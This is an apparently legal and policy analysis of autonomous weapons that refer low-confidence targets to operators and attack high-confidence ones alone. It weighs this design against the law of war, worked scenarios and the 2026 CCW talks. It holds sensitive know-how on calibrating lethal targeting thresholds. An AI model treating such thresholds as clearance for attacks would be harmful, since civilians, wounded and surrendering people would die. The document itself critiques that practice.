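Adil Haque, another legal scholar, sets a minimum standard of evidence for every attack on a person. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, he would require more certainty as the target's military value falls, because he considers mistakenly killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

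Schmitt and Schauss put their own version into a formula that compares the expected value of an attack with the expected harm of a misidentification. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right, *V* the value of the attack if it is, and *U* the harm if it is wrong. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy the target in both cases, and destroying a real target is sure to have the intended effect, their condition becomes:

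*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *U*, or *p* > *U* / (*U* + *V*)

If the harm of a mistake is 19 times the value of the attack, the attacker needs more than 95% certainty. If the two are equal, anything above 50% is enough. If the attack is worth four times the harm, the threshold drops to 20%, so the formula would allow an attack on a building that is nearly four times as likely to be civilian as military.

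That last result is very hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, and Haque's minimum would rule it out. Schmitt and Schauss say that a highly valuable target may justify a significant likelihood of misidentification, but they warn against applying the formula mechanically because nobody can calculate its values precisely. The formula closely resembles the comparison of consequences that engineers use to set thresholds. A programme should not present the output of such a comparison as a legal finding.

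The contextual view has the best support. Britain, Norway, the US Manual and the Red Cross all make the acceptable doubt depend on the circumstances. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting lists the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm an error would do. A weapon that uses a threshold of 0.95 everywhere and at all times does not adjust for the last two. If a programme uses one setting for a whole operation, it should choose the setting needed in the most demanding location, or else send every case from that location to an operator.

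### Why no treaty gives a percentage

The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 discussed the level of doubt but did not define it. An Australian proposal would have kept the presumption until a person's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and Britain would have ended it once there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal. Several delegations wanted wording that an ordinary soldier could understand, and the US delegation doubted that soldiers risking their lives would give doubtful objects the benefit of a presumption.

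A percentage would also leave out the quality of the evidence. One blurred frame and three weeks of surveillance might both produce an estimate of 95%, but the second estimate is much less likely to fall sharply when new information arrives. Haque's requirement that evidence be reliable enough to support a belief addresses this difference.

The US Manual therefore rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Boothby agrees, and would have liked the Manual to add that courtroom ideas of proof do not suit targeting decisions, which often rest on information that no court would admit.

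### Whether a threshold can stand in for legal doubt

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that the law's vagueness causes problems. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, the former military lawyer Brian Cox complains that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but can't say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. A threshold of 0.95 specifies that level. It also stays the same however tired the crew is, whereas three operators may interpret "reasonable certainty" in three different ways.

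Reviewers can also check a numerical threshold. If a unit lowers it to 0.80, a proper log records who did it and when, but nobody can log when an officer's standard of reasonableness became looser. A threshold also lets commanders estimate the total number of errors. A commander who accepts 2% doubt in each of 700 attacks should expect 14 wrong ones. Commanders rarely have such an estimate for human judgment, which may do worse.

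These are good reasons to use a threshold as a minimum condition for attacking, but it cannot replace the legal rule, because the score may not reflect how much doubt there is about whether an attack is lawful. A half-hidden vehicle that is firing at a patrol might score only 0.40, even though the patrol has no doubt that it is hostile. A plainly visible vehicle can score 0.99 even when there is strong reason to doubt that attacking it is lawful.

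The duty of good faith is also hard to apply above the threshold, because nobody forms a belief about the particular vehicle at the moment of attack. Boothby tentatively suggests that when systems respond automatically to very fast threats, the duty falls on the people who buy, test, install, activate, monitor and command them. If that also holds for slower weapons, the commander must honestly believe that the objects this system attacks in this place will, as a category, be military objectives. The commander cannot reasonably believe this without knowing what else is on the road and the error rate above the threshold, from tests whose calibration holds in local conditions.

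### A correctly identified vehicle that the weapon may not attack

Suppose the drone above the road detects an armoured personnel carrier and labels it correctly, with a confidence score of 0.99. The threshold is 0.95, so the drone attacks without referring the target to an operator. But the enemy has assigned this vehicle exclusively to carrying the wounded. It has four wounded people in the back, and mud covers most of the red cross on its side.

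The law protects vehicles used only for medical transport, including military ones, so the attack would be unlawful if anyone responsible knew or should have known what the vehicle was doing. The software's label is correct, given that its options are "tank", "truck" and "armoured personnel carrier". Better calibration would leave the score at 0.99, and the identification would still not be referred to an operator if the threshold were raised to 0.98. An operator might have noticed the corner of the cross, or that the vehicle was driving from the front towards a field hospital.

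Even if the enemy misused the ambulance to carry ammunition, an attacker would normally have to give a warning before the ambulance lost its protection. The US Manual includes such warnings in its examples of feasible precautions. A system that goes directly from score to attack has no step for giving a warning.

The same vehicle could raise other legal problems on other days, always with a score of 0.99:

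| What the vehicle is doing | Legal position | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying infantry across empty ground | Generally a lawful target | That nobody else is nearby |
| Standing still while its crew surrenders | The crew may not be attacked | What the crew is doing |
| Carrying infantry through a crowded market | Unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | How many people are close, and what destroying the vehicle would achieve |
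| Carrying infantry through the market, with open road two minutes ahead | The attacker should wait if that is feasible and would spare civilians | Where the vehicle is going, and whether the drone can follow it |

The second row comes from Article 41 of the Protocol, which protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds. The third is the rule of proportionality, which applies only after the attacker has established that the target is a military objective. Boothby criticises the US Manual for conflating these steps in its passage on doubt. A programme makes a similar mistake if it treats a high identification score as clearance for the whole attack.

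Additional software could address some of these questions by looking for medical emblems, counting people near the vehicle, or referring any case in a built-up area to an operator, whatever its score. The commander can answer others in advance by choosing a stretch of desert with no hospital or civilian traffic. Each safeguard needs its own tests, since an emblem detector that misses mud-covered crosses would not have saved the ambulance. The assessor should identify who or what checks each legal condition when the score is high.

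### When looking at the image is feasible

Article 57 requires feasible precautions, which creates a separate problem for selective referral. The US Manual defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain used the same definition when it ratified the Protocol. If a drone can circle for two minutes while an operator examines a vehicle scored 0.84, it can usually do the same for one scored 0.96. Referring the first vehicle therefore shows that a human check is practically possible.

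The operators in the earlier example were too few to review all 1,000 objects, but a threshold of 0.80 left 160 of their minutes unused. They need some of that time as a reserve for surges, and the programme should be able to explain why they do not use the rest to review cases above the threshold. Engineers want a threshold that falls when the queue is long, but Article 57 also gives a reason to raise it whenever the queue is short.

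If tests show that operators do not improve on the software's judgment of the same image, verification may instead require a second sensor or a call to a nearby unit.

Many of the Manual's other examples take no operator time. Software can instantly compare every target with a list of protected sites, so lack of time is hardly an excuse for omitting that step. The Manual also suggests re-examining previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives. According to the reports on the Minab strike, officials skipped this kind of re-examination.

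The law allows for haste. When it released the update, the Department of Defense said that the law of war does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", based on good-faith assessments of the information they have. Troops under fire can check less than planners with a day to spare. But it seems doubtful that a unit can rely on time pressure it created itself by taking on more targets than its staff can examine, when nothing forces it to attack them that day. The Manual refers to the time and resources "reasonably available", which leaves room to ask why the unit did not have more of them.

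Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, have criticised the Manual for requiring "feasible precautions" instead of "all feasible precautions". Without the word "all", officials running a programme might claim that testing the software was one feasible precaution and that they did not have to take any others. An ally bound by the Protocol could not make that argument, since Article 57 requires everything feasible.

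Boothby disagrees with the Manual's view that practices that reduce cognitive bias, such as training and having a separate team challenge an assessment, go beyond what the law requires. He argues that if a military knows that a bias causes misidentifications and knows how to reduce it, doing so is part of taking feasible precautions. If he is right, a programme whose own tests reveal automation bias has a legal as well as a technical reason to correct it, including through the design of the operator's screen.

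### Incoming missiles

For a few kinds of target, knowing the type almost settles whether an attack is lawful. An anti-ship missile flying towards a frigate has no crew that could surrender or be wounded. It has no civilian use, and destroying it offers an obvious military advantage. Over open sea, the debris may not endanger anyone. Once the software has correctly labelled the missile, an operator has hardly any legal question left to answer, and human review may not be feasible with only seconds left.

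The argument for letting a system act on its own high scores is strongest in defence against fast-moving threats. Boothby accepts that the determination that such a threat is a military objective may be "human or otherwise", as long as the defence can make it properly. The exemptions from senior review in Directive 3000.09 for defence against time-critical and saturation attacks follow a similar logic.

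Even then, the argument holds only if the label is right, and labels can be wrong, as when the Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado. A programme that relies on this argument should show how rarely its software mistakes aircraft for missiles, and restrict automatic fire to periods and sectors in which friendly and civilian flights are absent or reliably tracked.

Low scores are harder to handle in missile defence, because a crew with twenty seconds barely has time to answer a referral. Holding fire is the safer default over a road, but on a frigate it might kill the crew. The British and French statements about protecting troops support firing in some doubtful cases of this kind, and Nasu and Watts quote Boothby's view that, against a surprise attack, an object's dubious character may be enough to justify attacking it. Firing by default could therefore be lawful for a ship under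 missile attack, though a programme would have to justify it specifically for that situation.

Tanks in an open desert war between regular armies fall somewhere in between. Their type is strong evidence that they are military objectives, and Corn would require little more information before an attack. But tanks have crews who can surrender, and the vehicles beside them may be carrying wounded. Unlike with a missile, someone often has time to look at a tank that is several kilometres from the nearest troops.

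## Comparing the arrangement with what states ask for in the UN talks

The law of war does not expressly require a person to look at each target before a weapon attacks it, and governments have argued for years about whether to add such a rule. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

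The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The day before, France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The report therefore does not legally bind the United States, but an assessor can use it to see what allies may expect of a weapon based on their territory and which rules a later agreement might contain.

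### Whether the report covers selective referral

Paragraph 25 of the report analysed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon that attacks without consulting an operator when its confidence score is high fits this definition, no matter how many low-confidence identifications it refers to operators.

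Choosing the target type and the threshold beforehand does not change this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, kept a weapon within the definition even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated a similar understanding hours before the group adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets within which the system itself chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class remains covered. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, so an order to attack "T-72s scored above 0.9" does not count as a human selection of targets under either text.

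The two texts differ on weapons that could attack on their own but normally do not. In den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. The definition would therefore cover a drone whose software can carry out a whole attack, even if the unit's rules require an operator to approve each attack. Under the directive, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous.

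The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that paragraph 25, read literally, could also cover sensors and analytical software that might feed data into an attack. On that reading, a decision-support tool, which the directive leaves out, might count as part of a weapon, though Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. A second classifier that receives the low-scoring cases therefore can't take the operator's place.

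### What the report requires of people

The December draft treated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with international law, but the adopted report refers to "control and human judgement". Delegations argued hard over the word order, according to the Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted "human" to come first, because the new order might allow a machine to exercise control.

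Pakistan had explained the terms "human judgement" and "human control" in September 2025. Human judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target. One example is setting the area, the duration and the characteristics of targets. By these definitions, a confidence threshold is also a form of control, but it does not settle any of the questions that make up judgement.

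The table compares the December draft's main measures with the adopted report.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Selective referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Disputed for cases above the threshold |
| Types of target, duration and area | Limits on all three | Probably kept | Needs limits that are separate from the score |
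| Number of engagements | A limit on those the weapon carries out alone | Dropped | Meets the draft only if the programme sets a cap |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Reportedly dropped | Conflicts with the draft if software moves the threshold |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Probably kept | Passes if someone can switch the weapon off in time |
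| Effects of attacks | No use if nobody can anticipate and limit them as the law requires | Dropped | Depends on tests of the scores |

The limits on types of target, duration and area, and the means of deactivating a weapon, probably survived the final session. Human Rights Watch (2026) and 한겨레21 both describe what the session cut, and neither mentions these measures. In den Bosch also told a later meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgment, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

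The status of the rule on changes to the mission is less certain. 한겨레21 reports that it was removed, but Türkiye was still citing paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, hours before the group adopted the report. An assessor who relies on this point should check the official document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The limit on the number of engagements would have greatly reduced unseen errors. In the operation with 1,000 objects and a threshold of 0.95, the system attacks 700 objects without review. If it had to stop after 50 such attacks until a person had checked the results, there would be about one wrong attack before the check at the expected error rate of 2%. If the scores were badly calibrated and the real rate were 10%, there would be about five, compared with 70 without a limit. A programme can adopt such a limit without waiting for a treaty.

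The rule on mission changes matters when operators are short of time. Engineers have proposed confidence thresholds that fall automatically as the operators' queue grows. Under the December draft, a system that lowered its own threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 would arguably have modified its mission significantly without human intervention. If the final text has no such rule, the main restraints on this practice will be the approval of the weapon and the commander's orders.

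The ability to deactivate a weapon is a weak safeguard because it doesn't let an operator notice that the next target is, for example, a bulldozer. A crew could satisfy the December draft with a switch that turns off the whole weapon, even if the display never shows the vehicles that scored above the threshold. A self-destruct mechanism, which would also have satisfied the draft, has the same limitation.

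Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of references to ethical considerations and to design and development. The loss of the reference to development matters for selective referral because engineers often choose the threshold at that stage. The final session also removed requirements for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which were not in the December draft but had been added by June. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The University of Nottingham's delegation defined it as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. For selective referral, that would mean logging each score, the threshold in force and the outcome. The US Department of Defense's own ethical principles for AI include traceability, so a US programme should still keep such a log despite the deletion.

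States disagreed about the rule on anticipating and limiting an attack's effects. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, because surprises are common in battle. The United States called the rule redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the rule had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing duties. If the United States and Austria are both right that the rule restated the law, deleting it does not lower the legal standard, and a programme that can't estimate its unseen errors still has the same difficulty meeting it.

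### The November Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the report. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

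The conference also decides by consensus, so the majority could not impose this. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russian objections that an all-night session did not overcome. The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a news summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

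Early on 21 November, the conference adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, 2026).

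Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". It is unlikely to produce binding rules soon, because any party can still block them. Thöni expects states to work out in the next stage which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. Weapons that use selective referral could fall into either group, depending on the target and the setting.

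Russia would leave that choice to each government. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control important for complying with the law but said that states should decide its forms and methods. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Under this position, a state could approve selective referral at any threshold if it judged its own methods of control sufficient and complied with existing law. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine international law.

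### Whether a threshold set in advance is human judgment

The United States has said in working papers to the expert group that people can exercise judgment through automation, and that an operator who approves each strike reflexively exercises little judgment. On this view, the important question is whether the weapon carries out a decision that somebody has properly considered.

Suppose a commander spends two days studying a valley. The commander reads the weapon's test results, confirms that civilians have left, restricts the weapon to one model of tank and accepts that about 2% of its unreviewed attacks may be wrong. Another commander requires an operator to approve every attack, but the operator accepts each label after a glance. The first commander has thought much harder about whom the weapon may kill, although nobody reviews the identifications that score above the threshold.

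In the running example, requiring operators to approve every attack could leave them too little time to use the judgment that the rule is meant to protect. If the three operators had to approve attacks on all 1,000 objects in two hours, they would have less than 22 seconds for each, about as long as officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets. They would also spend most of their time on the 700 labels scored 0.98, of which only 14 are wrong. If the system referred only the 180 most doubtful objects, they would have two minutes for each.

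That argument shows that hurried approval is a poor form of judgment, but it doesn't show that attacking without approval is a good one, because the commander could also bring in more operators or attack fewer targets. The comparison assumes a fixed number of attacks, which is usually not the case outside an enemy assault.

The argument also requires that a commander actually made the decision the software carries out. If an engineer chose 0.95 because it was a common setting, or the software lowered the threshold when the queue grew, the software is not carrying out anyone's considered judgment. A programme that relies on the US position should therefore be able to show what the commander knew about errors in identifications above the threshold when approving it. A programme could meet every technical specification and still be unable to show this.

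Even a careful commander can judge only what is foreseeable, and cannot know at nine in the morning whether a tank crew will be surrendering at three in the afternoon. The commander can reduce the risk of unforeseen changes by limiting the mission's length, its area and the types of target. The dispute between the United States and its critics is therefore largely about how much circumstances may change between a human decision and an attack before the decision no longer covers that attack.

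Türkiye joined the consensus on terms close to the US view. In its statement for the record, it said it understood the report's references to control and human judgment as neither adding to existing law nor requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the paragraph on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised. Selective referral could be allowed under this reading if a commander had authorised the threshold and the other limits. Türkiye's statement shows that states could agree on the words "human judgement" without agreeing that anyone has to look at a particular target.

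### What the critics ask for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not demand human approval of every attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the measures in the July draft and proposes two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

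It limits the objects that may be attacked because an object's status can change before the attack. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may go back to carrying only civilians by the afternoon, so an attack that was lawful when the commander planned it could hit a protected vehicle. A warship's status rarely changes in this way. The December draft restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the July draft no longer did. Selective referral could satisfy this limit if the labels on which the weapon may act cover only such objects, but not if they include "truck" or "bus".

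The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law by attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces might adopt these weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still cover a system that attacked people scored above 0.99 and referred all others to an operator. The ICRC repeated its call for a ban on 3 December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

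Human Rights Watch likewise wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and wants the text to refer to human rights law. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the provision for a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack complies with legal duties and ethical considerations. Selective referral lets a human make that assessment for each case below the confidence threshold, but for cases above it the commander can assess only the mission as a whole.

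Stop Killer Robots bases its objection on accountability. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Suppose the system gives a school bus a score of 0.98 for "armoured vehicle" and attacks it. The operator never saw the bus, and the commander approved a threshold at which tests had shown a 2% error rate. A programme can name the official who accepted that rate, which is better than naming nobody, but that official accepted it for many attacks as a whole and made no decision about this bus.

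The coalition also wants to preserve the "quality and substance" of human decisions, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Preserving them would rule out reflexive approvals as firmly as the US argument does. The United States treats poor approvals as a reason to accept judgment exercised earlier, through automation, but a supporter of Stop Killer Robots could use the same evidence to argue for giving operators more time and information.

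The most restrictive demand is that a human give the final order to fire. The news summary in Ziegler describes nearly 100 countries as favouring negotiations on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without such an order. This ban would prohibit all lethal attacks on targets identified with confidence above the threshold, because those targets are not referred to an operator. However, a state can support negotiations without accepting this rule, so these states do not necessarily all oppose selective referral in every setting.

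### The same threshold at sea and in a town

Suppose a frigate's gun fires automatically at objects labelled "anti-ship missile" with a score above 0.95 and refers those with lower scores to the crew. The frigate is in open sea, with no friendly or civilian aircraft in the sector, and a missile would arrive within twenty seconds. Suppose also that an armed ground robot has the same threshold, but attacks armoured vehicles in a town where people still live. The robot could usually wait two minutes for an operator to look.

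The table applies each position to these invented cases. None of the governments or organisations has ruled on them.

| Position | Frigate | Ground robot in the town |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Acceptable if human judgment is appropriate to the setting | Possible, but much harder to justify |
| Russia | For the state to decide | For the state to decide |
| Türkiye | Acceptable within limits a human has authorised | Acceptable in principle within such limits |
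| ICRC | Probably acceptable with limits on area and duration | Probably unacceptable, and prohibited if it targets people |
| Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | Depends on how much control the crew has | Unacceptable without meaningful human control |
| A final human order for every lethal attack | Covered if the gun could kill someone | Unacceptable |

The United States, Russia and Türkiye could accept both systems, but for different reasons. The US position requires judgment suited to the place, so a commander would have to show why a threshold that works at sea also suits the town. Russia would leave the form of control to the state that uses the weapon, and Türkiye's statement focuses on whether a human authorised the limits.

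The ICRC's position would probably allow the frigate's gun but not the robot. The robot may satisfy the limit to targets that are military by nature, but it conflicts with the rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, which the ICRC wanted states to keep. Residents may walk past a vehicle after the commander has approved the mission, and labelling the vehicle correctly does not show whether anyone is near it.

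A rule requiring a final human order in every case could prohibit both. The rule might not cover a gun that could only destroy missiles, but the Patriot losses show that a missile defence can kill aircrew. If states applied the rule to the frigate, its crew could die if they answered too slowly. The December draft left open the possibility of excluding certain types of system from its definition, and a treaty could exclude missile defence in this way. For the robot, the rule would mean a two-minute delay and perhaps let some targets escape.

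A score of 0.95 is also less reliable in the town if targets are rarer there. Suppose that developers calibrated both systems on equal numbers of targets and other objects. If about half of the fast objects approaching the frigate are missiles, its labels scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time. If only one in a hundred vehicles in the town is a target, the robot's labels with that score are right only 16% of the time, so about five out of six attacks based on them would be wrong. The US, Russian and Turkish positions do not require a state to accept such a result, but an assessor who compared only the thresholds would miss it.

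### Referring cases by consequence

A system could refer cases based on the consequences of a mistake, whatever the confidence score. It might refer any target with people nearby, any target close to a protected site, and any case in a setting that testers had not covered. The formula for setting thresholds already takes consequences into account. If a crowd makes a wrong engagement 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the threshold rises to 0.999, which few scores would reach. Referral by consequence would send the case to an operator even at 0.999.

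Under this rule, the frigate's gun would rarely refer a missile over empty sea and the ground robot would refer most of its cases in the town, without anyone changing a threshold. Operators would therefore see the correctly identified vehicle beside a market stall, which they don't see when referral depends on confidence alone.

The rule works only if the system can detect the consequences. In the operation with 1,000 objects, suppose that 200 of the 700 objects above the threshold have people nearby. If the software detects the people in nine cases out of ten, it refers 180 of these objects and attacks the other 20 without review. Testers would have to measure these misses separately, because the confidence score for "tank" does not show them. Maps of schools and hospitals would help with fixed sites but not with a family sheltering behind a wall. For unfamiliar settings, a list of tested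 places and conditions is a safer basis for referral than software that relies on the image alone.

The system would still refer the 300 low-scoring objects, so operators would receive 480 cases. At two minutes each, they would need 960 minutes but have only 360. A unit short of time might leave the confidence threshold at 0.95 and narrow the definition of "nearby". Reducing the radius from 100 metres to 50 would cut the search area to a quarter, and would perhaps reduce referrals for people nearby by a similar proportion. An approval that fixes the confidence threshold therefore needs to fix this distance too.

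How far the rule meets the objections depends on whether "people nearby" includes a target's crew. If it does, the system must refer every crewed tank to an operator and can act alone only against objects such as missiles and uncrewed drones. That would be stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which allows autonomous attacks on tanks. If the crew do not count, the system could still attack a tank on its own while its crew are surrendering inside, unless it can recognise the surrender.

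The rule would partly satisfy Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, because a person would decide the cases in which the system had detected people at risk. It would not satisfy a demand that a human give the final order for every attack, since the system would still act alone when it detected nobody. It fits the US position well, because it concentrates human attention in the settings where judgment is most valuable. Russia's position would allow states to adopt the rule but would not require them to.

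The timeout default matters even more here than in referral by confidence. If the system refers a vehicle because it is beside a crowd and no operator answers, the weapon should hold fire unless the vehicle is itself about to kill someone. Designers might be tempted to let the weapon fire because the vehicle has a score of 0.99, but a high score does not reduce the harm to the crowd.
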